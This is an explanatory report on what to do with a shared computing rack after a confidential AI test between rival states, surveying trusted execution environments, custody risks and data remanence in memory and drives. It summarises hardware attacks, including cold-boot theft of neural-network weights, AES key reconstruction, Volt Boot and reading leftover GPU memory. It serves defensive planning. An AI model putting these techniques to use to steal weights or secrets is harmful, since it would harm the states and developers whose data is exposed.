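# Erasing, keeping or destroying the hardware after a confidential AI test between states

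## What is left over when a confidential test between two states ends

In a confidential AI test between two states, one state measures what the other's AI model can do, without the tester revealing its questions or the model's developer handing over the model. Both states load their material onto the same computers, run the test there and take away only a result in a form they agreed on beforehand.

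Governments might want such tests because an agreement to limit dangerous AI is hard to rely on if nobody can check it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that a state could use them to check that a rival's AI capabilities are advancing slowly, or to check a claim the rival makes about a model. They add that such tests are difficult because the model on the machine has to be the right one, the process has to be secure for both sides, and the questions have to measure something real.

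After the test, the computers may still contain some of both states' secret data, and someone has to take possession of the machines. Most tests of this kind have only been proposed, so the example here is invented.

### One test, in numbers

The developer state has built a large language model and wants to keep its weights secret. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run or alter it without permission. This model has one trillion weights of one byte each, for a total of 1 terabyte (TB).

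The testing state has written 10,000 test items, each a question or task with rules for grading the answer. Each item is 2 kilobytes (kB), roughly a page of plain text, so the full set is 20 megabytes (MB).

The two delegations meet around a rack of accelerators, which are processors built for AI computation, such as the GPUs in data centres. Each accelerator has its own working memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked in the same package as the processor. A pilot test in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used an NVIDIA H100 accelerator with 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM. The weights in the example would need at least 13 of these accelerators, each holding a slice of the model. The rack also contains ordinary processors with their own main memory, drives that keep data when the power is off, and many smaller chips on the circuit boards.

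Only the agreed result leaves the room. If that is the share of items solved, to a tenth of a per cent, it can take 1,001 values and carries about 10 bits of information. A full list of passes and fails for all 10,000 items is 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kB, which is less than a single item. It would be hard to smuggle out much confidential information in results like these. A free-text report could hide more, so the two sides would have reason to forbid it.

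By the end of the test, the rack holds more than the two files that went in. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a study of recent accelerators, lists the data that is readable in main memory and on the links between chips when a model runs without special protection. Besides the prompts and the weights, this includes the text that the model generates and its key-value cache, a working record of the text it has processed so far. Some of this material is sensitive for both sides, since an answer to a secret question reveals something about both the question and the model. Trask and colleagues add program code, because the software that runs the model and the software that grades it may both contain trade secrets. The developer state therefore has some small secrets to protect as well as the weights, which are enormous.

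### What a protected processor promises

Most proposals for keeping the two sides apart during the test rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. Some sources call it a secure enclave. Trask and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key for signing statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the signature of a genuine chip.
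2. When the TEE starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything that the TEE holds in memory. Software inside the TEE encrypts whatever goes to the drives, with keys that exist only in that protected memory.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of all the software it is running. Each party compares this with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to, which it can compute for itself from public source code, and sends its secrets only if the two match.
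4. The TEE runs code that both parties have approved, and releases the result.
5. The TEE stops, and the chip destroys the memory key.

If everything works, the key no longer exists when the test ends, so any data left in the rack's memory and on its drives is unreadable.

Rival states would have trouble taking that on trust. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee holds as long as the company that operates the computers and the company that makes the chips do not collude. The lowest layers of software in the processor are also closed-source, so users depend on the vendor for them. An American company designs the H100, so a Chinese delegation would have to believe that it was not helping the American government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into AI chips. Scher and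 Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

The two technologies that Trask and colleagues give as examples, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect the main memory of the central processor. That leaves open whether the HBM on the accelerator is encrypted in the same way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* states that GPU memory is, but it does so in the introduction to a study of speed, which is weak evidence for a state with a trillion weights to protect.

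### Why neither side wants the other to have the rack

The custodian is whoever physically holds the equipment after the test. If that is the developer state, its own weights are not at risk, but its engineers can search the equipment for the test items for as long as they like. If they find the items, they can train the next model on the answers, and the next test will measure little more than how well that model has learned them.

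This can happen without any bad intent. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. A government's test items may also reveal more than a commercial benchmark would, because a question about a pathogen or a way to break into networks shows what the testing state knows and what worries it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing neglect the evaluator's secrets in particular.

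If the testing state takes the rack instead, its test items are safe but the other state's model weights are exposed. With some laboratory work, the testing state might recover the weights and so obtain its rival's model. Leaving the rack with either state therefore endangers only the other's secret, while leaving it with a third party endangers both.

The weights are 50,000 times larger than the test items. The entire test fits into 0.025 per cent of one H100's memory. If erasure missed that much memory anywhere in the rack, the missed part could contain the whole test but only one fifty-thousandth of the model.

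Fragments of the test and of the weights also differ in value. A custodian who recovers 1 per cent of the test has 100 complete items, each useful for training. One per cent of the weights is 10 GB, which probably cannot be made to run without the other 99 per cent. It is uncertain how much of the weights would be enough, since someone who had most of them might repair the rest with further training.

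Someone moving the secrets out through a hidden channel at 1 kB per second would need about five and a half hours for the test items and about 32 years for the weights.

The testing state needs almost complete erasure before it lets the rack go, while the developer state can tolerate some residue. But the developer state loses far more if the erasure fails completely, because nobody can take back a copied model, whereas the testing state can write new test items if it learns of a leak.

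### Secrets that got out and secrets that stayed in

Secrets can remain in the machines after the test, but they can also leave while it is running, through a network cable, a hidden transmitter or a guard with a memory stick. In larger clusters, the timing of traffic between GPUs might reveal something about the model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, lists this risk as a topic for future research. The 2026 pilot's designers worried about hidden code, so they let each side black out parts of its program, provided that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.

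If such measures fail, what happens to the rack afterwards is irrelevant, because shredding the drives does nothing about a copy already in another country. Disposition, the final decision to return, keep, store, reuse or destroy the equipment, affects only the data still inside it. An expensive disposition therefore makes sense only when the two sides have controlled leaks during the test about as strictly as they control the equipment afterwards.

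The developer state could plant code that copies the test items to an obscure chip in the rack during the test and leaves them there until the rack comes home. A monitor on the outgoing traffic would detect nothing, because nothing would have left the room. The test items would leak only when the custodian opened the machine, so the disposition of the hardware is the last chance to prevent the leak. At 20 MB, the test items are small enough to hide this way, but the weights almost certainly are not.

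### What the two states can do with the equipment

| Outcome | Who holds the machines afterwards | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The state that supplied them | It searches them for the other side's secret |
| Keep | A state that did not supply them, usually the host | The same search, and the supplier loses its hardware |
| Store jointly | Both states, or a third party acting for them | Both secrets may stay recoverable for as long as the store lasts |
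| Reuse | The test site, for further tests | The next test runs on machines that may hold remnants of the last one |
| Destroy | Nobody | The hardware is lost, and both sides must be sure that the right parts went into the shredder |

The states can erase the hardware before doing any of these, and they can treat parts of the rack differently, for example by destroying the drives and returning the rest. Accelerators are expensive, which is a reason to return or reuse them.

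The United States and China are in dispute over the hardware itself, whatever data it holds. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The most advanced NVIDIA chip that China can buy under licence is the H200. If a test in China used anything newer, leaving the rack there would amount to an export that the US government currently refuses to allow.

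### The pilots

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a small trial with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. The test ran in a TEE on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest approving code.

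After the test, the TEE shut down and removed any remaining data, following software that all parties had approved. The published account describes no inspection of the machine, and there was little reason for one because the model and the five questions were public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the real goal of protecting actual confidential assets.

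In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute ran one test with prompts from the unpublished part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. A second test used prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute on harmful content in the Singaporean context. This second test fairly closely resembles the running example, because a government body supplied the prompts and a foreign company kept its weights secret.

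The resemblance does not extend to custody. The H100 was in Google's cloud, so the model's developer also operated the machine, both before and after the test. Trask and colleagues write that the participants decommission the TEE at the end, but this disposes only of a virtual machine. The physical accelerator presumably went on to serve other customers. In the table's terms, this is reuse with one of the two parties as custodian. Encryption was the evaluators' only protection against that party.

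Of the two parties, only the one that launches the TEE can turn it off. The chip destroys the memory key only when the TEE stops, so that party may also be able to decide how long the secrets remain readable, unless the agreed software shuts itself down. Google and Singapore can probably accept this, but two rival states would want to settle it in writing.

### What the proposals offer, and where diplomacy stands

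Researchers who write about verification between rivals tend to propose putting the machines on neutral ground. Scher and Thiergart discuss mutually trusted data centres, perhaps in a neutral country, that all parties believe are secure enough not to leak. These would re-run samples of a state's declared computing work, though the same building could host a test. They call such infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose smaller "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure, and list them, along with tamper-proof enclosures for servers, among the things that still need to be built.

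The *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in March 2026, covers tests between states inside TEEs and repeats the warning about state attackers, but it doesn't say what happens to the hardware afterward. A permanent site would postpone the decision about what to do with the hardware until a part failed or relations between the two states broke down. Until then, the machines would stay in place between tests, and each test would add another pair of secrets to whatever the earlier ones had left.

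Friendly governments already test models together. UK AISI describes a joint exercise by several national institutes. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The tasks came from public benchmarks, so they were not secret.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

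In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Two states can do that with documents alone, without loading anything onto a shared machine.

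The outside experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect even less, foreseeing a mechanism for the two states to notify each other of incidents but no technological cooperation. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Bessent reported one AI outcome from the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement. Coverage of the dialogue up to late November mentions no joint test of a model. The presidents are due to meet next in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

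## What working memory keeps after the power is cut

The weights and the test items stay in working memory for a short time after the rack loses power. How long depends on the type of memory, its temperature and, to a surprising degree, the individual module. Engineers call information that survives power-off or deletion data remanence. In a cold-boot attack, an attacker cuts the power, often after chilling the memory to slow the loss, and reads what is left.

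### How a memory cell loses its bit

Main memory and HBM are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each DRAM cell stores one bit in a tiny capacitor, which is either charged or uncharged. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller has to keep reading and rewriting every cell, which is called refreshing. In HBM2, the second generation of HBM, each cell is typically refreshed every 32 milliseconds, according to *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran et al., 2023).

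Without refreshing, a memory cell drifts to its ground state, which is 0 in some parts of a chip and 1 in others, depending on the wiring. About half of all bits already hold their ground-state value when the power is cut, so fully decayed memory still matches the original in about half of its bits. An error rate of 50 per cent therefore means that all the data is lost.

The refresh interval has a large safety margin because it has to suit the weakest cells in the hottest conditions. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) reports that 24 chips from three manufacturers, tested at room temperature, showed no errors until the interval reached one second.

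Heat speeds up the leak, though the size of the effect differs between studies. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) covers 368 chips of LPDDR4, a low-power type of DRAM, and reports about ten times as many failures for every 10 °C of warming. *Understanding Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern DRAM Chips* (2017) shows a much weaker effect. After about two seconds without refreshing, the average module had 66 failed cells at 20 °C and 2,510 at 70 °C, roughly a doubling per 10 °C.

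A simple model shows what this means for an attacker. If charged cells lose their charge at a constant average rate, the share that still holds it after t seconds is

S = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average lifetime of a charge at the given temperature. Anyone who reads the memory then gets (1 + S)/2 of the bits right, because the uncharged half cannot leak.

Suppose that the lifetime τ is 5 seconds at 40 °C and doubles with every 10 °C of cooling. Ten seconds after the power cut at 40 °C, only 13.5 per cent of the charged cells still hold their charge, and 57 per cent of the bits are correct, little better than guessing. At −50 °C the lifetime is 512 times longer, about 43 minutes, so after ten seconds 99.6 per cent of the charged cells remain charged and 99.8 per cent of the bits are correct.

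The doubling is the weaker of the two published temperature effects. With a tenfold effect, the lifetime at −50 °C would be 158 years. That is not credible, because the tenfold effect was measured on chips that went unrefreshed for only a few seconds and were never nearly that cold. Real memory also decays along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. The model therefore overestimates the damage in the first moments, when an attacker would be at work.

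### The 2008 experiments

Before 2008, most security experts assumed that memory lost its contents almost as soon as the power failed. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) tested this on six computers built between 1999 and 2007. They filled parts of the memory with a pseudorandom pattern, waited, read the pattern back and counted the bits that had changed.

At operating temperatures between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the machine whose memory faded fastest lost all its data in about 2.5 seconds. The paper gives about 35 seconds for the slowest, but this is probably too short, because its table shows error rates of 41 per cent for one machine after 60 seconds and for another after two minutes.

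The team then took four of the machines and, while they were running, sprayed the memory chips with an upside-down can of air duster, which cooled them to about −50 °C. These are the longest power cuts in the published results for each machine:

| Machine | Memory type and year | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SDRAM, 1999 | 300 s | 50% | 0.000095% |
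| B | DDR, 2001 | 600 s | 50% | 0.000036% |
| C | DDR, 2003 | 360 s | 42% | 0.00144% |
| D | DDR2, 2006 | 80 s | 50% | 0.18% |

Machine D was the newest of the four and lost its data fastest. Halderman and colleagues attributed this to the denser cells of newer memory. They also cooled a module from machine A, removed it and kept it in liquid nitrogen for an hour, after which 0.17 per cent of its bits were wrong. They concluded that data might last for hours or days with enough cooling.

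They describe three ways to read the remains:

1. The attacker restarts the machine and loads a tiny program that copies out the memory. The operating system may get a chance to clean up first.
2. The attacker cuts the power briefly and then starts the same program, so the operating system has no time to clean up.
3. The attacker moves the memory modules to another computer, so the original machine's start-up software cannot clear them either.

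Once any machine starts up with the memory in it, the controller refreshes the cells again and the decay stops, which gives the attacker plenty of time.

Some of the computers, mainly servers and high-end desktops with error-correcting (ECC) memory, cleared their memory at every start. ECC memory has to begin from a known state or it reports false errors. The rack's ordinary processors probably use ECC memory too. But clearing memory at startup only protects modules that stay in the machine, and an attacker can move them to a computer that doesn't clear its memory.

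### Newer memory modules

Manufacturers later added scrambling for electrical reasons. The memory controller combines everything it writes with a stream of pseudorandom bits. This is poor encryption because memory contains long runs of zeros, and a scrambled zero reveals the stream. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) reviews the later research and concludes that scrambling has not proved effective against cold-boot attacks. However, it reports that newer modules are harder to move to another machine with their data intact than the DDR2 modules of the 2000s.

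The best recent figures come from *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb. The company tested twelve modules of DDR4 and DDR5, the two latest generations of ordinary main memory, at 18 to 19 °C without cooling. Three desktop DDR5 modules lost all their data immediately. The laptop DDR5 modules took at most about four seconds, and most of the DDR4 modules were blank within seven.

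After 20 seconds without power, only 5.8 per cent of the bits in one DDR4 module had changed, and the module took two minutes to lose everything. A larger module from the same maker's product line lost nearly everything immediately. A state that tests one module could therefore be badly wrong about the rest of the rack.

The engineers ran each series only once. The data that seemed to vanish instantly may have survived, because if a machine scrambles its memory with a new key at every start, intact data looks as random as decayed data. A state would have to rule this out before relying on such results.

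3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends waiting two minutes after shutdown before leaving a computer unattended. Two delegations could easily watch a rack for that long, and they could watch it overnight if they worried that a module might retain data longer than any in the test. The recommendation assumes that nobody has cooled the memory, so the delegations would also have to watch the rack before shutdown.

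### Memory inside the accelerator's package

HBM sits in the same package as the processor, so nobody can unplug it. There seem to be no published cold-boot experiments on HBM or on LPDDR5, the successor to LPDDR4, but researchers have taken measurements of HBM for another purpose.

In a study of how repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs neighbouring rows, Olgun and colleagues measured ordinary leakage separately. They wrote a pattern to rows of HBM2 chips, stopped refreshing them and counted the errors. They found no errors after 34.8 milliseconds, but 0.013 per cent of the bits were wrong after 1.17 seconds and 0.134 per cent after 10.53 seconds. They held one of their six chips at 82 °C and let the others settle at their own temperatures. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), idle HBM2 chips averaged about 54 °C.

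If HBM decayed at this rate after a real power cut, a 2 kB test item would contain about 21 wrong bits after ten seconds. It would still be readable, like a page with 21 typing errors. About 1 per cent of the one-byte weights would contain an error.

However, the chips in the experiment still had power and only lacked refreshing. A real power cut probably destroys data much faster. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) reproduces tests of ordinary DRAM that still had power, in which fewer than 0.001 per cent of cells lost their data within three seconds at 45 °C, even in the worst module. 3mdeb's modules were much cooler, which should have slowed the loss, yet most lost nearly everything within seconds of the power cut. One plausible reason is that the transistor that holds the charge in each cell needs a steady voltage to stay off. The HBM figures are therefore best read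 as an upper limit on what survives, and the true figure could be close to zero.

The two states could measure how much data survives a power cut by testing an accelerator of the same model. They would fill its memory with a known pattern, cut the power, restart it and count the errors. One obstacle is that many machines clear ECC memory when they start, which erases any data that survived. 3mdeb had this problem with a server board and could not get usable results.

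Since the memory cannot move to another machine, the main concern is a restart that does not clear it. A restart may interrupt refreshing only briefly, and the HBM2 chips lost no data when it stopped for 35 milliseconds. To read the data, the custodian would have to run its own software on the accelerator before anything overwrote the HBM. If the accelerator scrubs its memory at every start, the custodian would first have to prevent this, perhaps with altered firmware. A state that could compel the manufacturer to sign such firmware would have an advantage.

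A well-equipped laboratory might also chill the whole package and try to connect the memory stack to a controller of its own. It would have to separate thousands of microscopic connections while keeping the stack cold. No published work shows this is possible, but the hour in liquid nitrogen suggests that lack of time may not be the obstacle.

### A neural network recovered from a chilled computer

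Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFreeze*, used a cold-boot attack to steal a neural network. Their target was an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator that plugs into another computer, in this case a Raspberry Pi. The model's files can be encrypted on the memory card, but the Raspberry Pi has to decrypt them into its own memory before it passes them to the accelerator. The researchers attacked that memory. (The paper calls it SRAM, although a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM.)

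The memory was fixed to the board, so they attacked it by restarting the machine. They chilled the chip with an air duster, swapped the memory card for one with their own software and started the machine. The start-up sequence resets the processor's cache but not the main memory, so their program could copy what the main memory held. They estimated that the attack cost less than 10 dollars.

The attack recovered more data at lower temperatures: 99.96 per cent at −30 °C, 99 per cent at −20 °C and only 62 per cent at −10 °C. Repeating it did not help much, because most of the errors fell in the same places each time and a majority vote could not remove them.

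The architecture, the plan of the network's layers, was stored in a text file with a strict format, so the researchers could repair it every time with a syntax checker and a dictionary. To find the weights, they searched the memory for long runs of numbers that were not valid text. Trained weights usually lie between −5 and +5, so the researchers treated any value outside that range as damaged and halved it until it fit. They also treated values very close to zero as damaged, and doubled them until they were large enough.

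The weights still had an error rate of about 0.04 per cent. The team ran the attack 100 times on each of six small image classifiers, and the copies lost at most 0.5 per cent of the original's accuracy in relative terms. The copies also shared the original's weaknesses. For one network, almost 98 per cent of the images that the researchers had altered to fool the original also fooled the copy. A rival with such a copy could use it to search in private for ways to attack the original.

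The researchers then simulated a worse recovery, in which 1 per cent of the ones and 0.1 per cent of the zeros flipped. Accuracy fell by as much as 70 per cent. To repair the damage, they trained the copy to reproduce the original's answers, a method called knowledge distillation. Training on 10,000 unlabelled images from a different collection reduced the loss to between 3 and 10 per cent.

The damaged weights were valuable in this repair. When the researchers trained the simplest of the six networks from scratch on half of the original data, it ended up 29 per cent worse than the original. A copy repaired from the damaged weights with the same data was less than 2 per cent worse. Only the repaired copy could learn from the original network's answers, which may explain part of the gap.

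Those answers would be harder to get after a test between states. Won and colleagues assume that the thief can get the device running again and keep querying it, but the custodian of the rack would have only what remained in memory, unless the developer state also offers the model to the public. The networks in the experiment were tiny, and it is unclear how well a language model with a trillion weights would work with the same share of errors.

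### Why weights tolerate damage and keys do not

A neural network adds up many weights to produce each result, so small errors tend to cancel out. A wrong bit does serious harm mostly when it changes the size of a number drastically, and such numbers are easy to spot. The test items can stay readable despite some errors because people can guess a damaged word from the words around it. But when 3mdeb's engineers garbled a short English sentence, it was already hard to understand with 10 per cent of the bits wrong.

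An encryption key has no such tolerance, because ciphers are designed so that a single wrong bit in the key turns the whole output into nonsense. Trying every possible correction soon becomes impractical. If 10 per cent of the ones in a 256-bit key have decayed, an attacker who has only the decayed key must search more than 2^56 candidates.

To save time, most encryption programs calculate a longer series of values from the key and keep it in memory. For AES, the most widely used cipher, a 256-bit key produces a series of 1,920 bits (Zimerman, Nachmani and Wolf, 2021, *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack*). Each bit depends on others in a known way, so the series works like an error-correcting code, and an attacker can use the bits that survive to work out the lost ones.

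In 2008, the Halderman team could reconstruct 128-bit AES keys with 15 per cent decay in a fraction of a second, and about half of those with 30 per cent decay within 30 seconds. Later methods work with far more decay. According to Zimerman and colleagues, one recovered every 128-bit key even when 76 per cent of the ones had decayed to zeros. For 256-bit keys, an earlier method succeeded in 99.4 per cent of cases at 65 per cent decay and never at 70 per cent, in an idealised model where no zeros changed to ones. Zimerman's team did better by combining a neural network with a logic solver.

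*FrozenTRU* (Kaihara, Tibouchi and Abe, 2026) extends such attacks to a newer kind of key, signature keys from the NTRU family. The paper assumes that fewer than 10 per cent of the ones and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the zeros have flipped, and describes this as easy to achieve.

A key in main memory is therefore not safe just because most of it has decayed. Even if the key survives, encrypting the rack's memory helps the developer state a little, because it magnifies the damage from decay. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and in the modes usual for memory encryption one flipped bit garbles a whole block. At the HBM error rate of 0.134 per cent, about one block in six would be unreadable even to someone with the right key. Without encryption, only about one weight in a hundred would be wrong.

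### Caches, registers and slow ageing

The key that a TEE uses to encrypt memory should never enter the DRAM. It stays inside the processor, where caches and many smaller stores use static random-access memory (SRAM). The two halves of an SRAM cell maintain each other's state while the power is on, so the cell needs no refreshing. When the power is cut, the cell normally loses its bit very quickly. A large accelerator also has tens of megabytes of cache, which could hold the entire set of test items.

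*From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), a study of attacks on smart-home devices, notes that SRAM keeps very little data after even a brief power cut, including at very low temperatures. Many designers have therefore moved their keys from DRAM to SRAM to defend against cold-boot attacks.

*SRAM Has No Chill* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2025) describes Volt Boot, an attack that gets around this defence without cooling. Modern chips supply power to their parts through separate networks, so an attacker can keep the memory's network powered from outside while the rest of the chip shuts down and restarts. Because the SRAM never loses power, its contents do not decay, and the attacker can recover caches and internal memory in full.

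The attack requires access to the right power connection on the circuit board and a start-up sequence that leaves the memory alone. It targets embedded chips, and apparently nobody has tried it on a data-centre accelerator. However, a custodian with a laboratory could reach the connection without much difficulty. When both sides agree to cut the power, they should therefore check that nobody has attached another supply.

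*Chypothermia* (2026) describes another approach, in which the attacker stops the chip's clock and uses extreme cold to preserve the data. The attacker then measures the stopped chip from outside, for example with a laser. The chip doesn't have to run any software and never starts up during the attack, so clearing its memory at start-up gives no protection.

All these attacks recover data that is still in the memory. Ageing, by contrast, can leave traces of data even after it has been overwritten. A transistor that stays in the same state for a long time changes slightly, an effect known as bias temperature instability. An SRAM cell that held a 1 for months may therefore tend towards a particular value when it next powers up. *Chypothermia* mentions earlier attacks that read such traces from start-up patterns or from small changes in signal delays. Such ageing attacks generally require the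 attacker to run its own software on the device after the erasure.

Halderman's team cites an older recommendation by the computer scientist Peter Gutmann that a key should not stay in one memory location for more than several minutes. In the rack, keys are probably the secrets most at risk from ageing, since a program may keep one in the same place throughout the test. Cached weights and test items change constantly, so they have little time to leave a trace in the memory cells. The weights in HBM stay at the same addresses, perhaps for days, but there is no published evidence that anyone could read them from an accelerator's aged cells. If the developer state were worried, it could reload the model at different addresses every few hours.

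### Data left between users of a GPU

Leftover data is easiest to read in a GPU that nobody has switched off. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) tested two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, Fermi and Kepler, to see whether one program could read what another had left behind, using only ordinary commands available to any programmer.

In the main test, one program filled part of the GPU's large working memory and ended. A second program then allocated the same amount of memory and copied its contents without writing anything to it first. The copy contained all of the first program's data. When the first program was an AES encryption tool, the researchers recovered the text and the key.

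They had similar success with shared memory, the small fast store next to the processor cores, provided that the second program ran before the first ended. On Kepler GPUs, they could also read parts of another program's memory while that program was still using it, by requesting more registers than the GPU had so that it used its large memory instead.

The researchers suspected that the manufacturers had chosen speed over security, since clearing gigabytes of memory after every task takes time. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) reports the same weakness more widely. GPUs and their drivers did not erase released memory, and users could not erase certain areas themselves, such as those holding program code and constants. One team cited in the survey recovered credit card numbers and e-mails from GPU memory.

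These GPUs are much older than an H100, so the results are weak evidence of what current drivers do. But they show that ending a program or virtual machine does not in itself erase anything from memory. On a GPU that keeps running, as Google's presumably did after the 2026 pilot, the controller keeps refreshing every memory cell, so the data does not fade. Unencrypted data then stays readable until something overwrites it.

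## Drives, firmware chips and fused keys that keep data without power

After a night without power, the rack's working memory is almost certainly blank, unless someone chilled it. The drives still hold their data, as do the small chips that store firmware, settings and logs, because manufacturers build these parts to keep data for years without electricity. The processors also contain keys that no command can erase.

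### An inventory of the rack

Some server manufacturers publish a statement of volatility for each model, which lists the parts that contain memory and records whether each one keeps its contents without power and how to clear it. Two delegations could start from such a statement, but it describes the machine as it left the factory. They would have to compare it with the actual circuit boards, because the state that prepared the rack could have added a chip or fitted a larger one.

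No one seems to have published an inspection of a server after a confidential AI test, so the right-hand column below is inferred from what each part does.

| Part | What it normally holds | What a test could leave there |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drives | Operating system, programs, files | Weights, test items, prompts, answers, program code, copies of memory saved after a crash |
| Management controller | Its own software, event logs | Start and stop times, temperatures, power use, error messages |
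| Network and data-processing cards | Firmware, settings, sometimes a complete operating system | Network addresses, traffic records, possibly copies of data that passed through |
| Firmware chips on the main board | Start-up software, settings | Changed settings, or data that someone has hidden |
| Memory chips on the accelerator board | Firmware, settings, error counts | Records of faults and of the protected mode |
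| Fuses in the processor | Permanent keys | Nothing from the test itself |

Only the drives have room for all the weights. Secrets can reach the drives even if nobody saves a file, because operating systems move data there when memory fills up and may write a copy of memory there when a program crashes. If the TEE works as intended, the drives receive only encrypted data, but this encryption doesn't protect the logs in the other parts.

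The management controller is a small separate computer, outside the TEE, that lets administrators start, stop and monitor the server remotely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the H100's protected mode, lists the controller among the routes by which an attacker can reach the accelerator's settings. The paper also mentions a memory chip attached to the accelerator, which can store whether the protected mode is on, and an external security chip that checks the firmware on some systems. Neither chip needs to handle weights or test items.

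Ordinary performance records can still reveal something about the model's design. Suppose each of the 13 accelerators can read 3 TB per second from its HBM. Together they need about 26 milliseconds to read the 1 TB of weights once. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. If it uses every weight for every token and works on one answer at a time, it cannot produce tokens faster than one per 26 milliseconds. If a log shows a token every 3 milliseconds, the model is probably using no more than an eighth of its weights for each one. The developer state may have wanted to keep that design choice secret.

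Planted code could also hide the test items in small chips until the rack is returned. A firmware chip on a server board typically holds tens of megabytes, and 20 MB of plain text compresses considerably. The hidden copy would have to replace something, such as the backup start-up software that many boards keep. A data-processing card with its own operating system has far more room. The delegations should therefore treat every chip that software can write to as a possible hiding place.

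### Why overwriting a file leaves the old copy behind

Most of these parts use some form of flash memory, which stores a bit as electric charge trapped in an insulated cell. The drives use a dense type called NAND flash, which is divided into blocks, each made up of pages. Wei, Grupp and colleagues studied chips with 64 to 256 pages per block in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011). Ahn and Lee give a typical figure of 1,024 in *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2019).

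A drive can write a single page, but writing can only turn 1s into 0s, and turning them back into 1s requires erasing the whole block. Changing one page in place would mean copying the rest of the block elsewhere, erasing the block and writing everything back. The drive avoids this with internal software called the flash translation layer, which keeps a table of where the data for each address is physically stored.

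Suppose that the testing state tries to delete its test items by overwriting the file with zeros:

1. The computer tells the drive to write zeros to the addresses of the file.
2. The drive writes the zeros to empty pages somewhere else and changes its table to point to them.
3. Any program that now reads the file gets zeros, but the original pages still contain the test items.

The drive also makes further copies without any command from the user. Each block survives only a limited number of erasures, so the drive spreads them evenly over all blocks, a process called wear levelling. When empty blocks run short, the drive performs garbage collection: it copies the pages still in use from several partly outdated blocks into a fresh block and marks the old blocks for erasure. The drive may delay that erasure because it takes time and power and shortens the drive's life. Ahn and Lee point out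 that until the erasure happens, the same data sits in at least two blocks, only one of which has an address. When Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to a drive and took it apart, they found up to 16 outdated copies of some of them.

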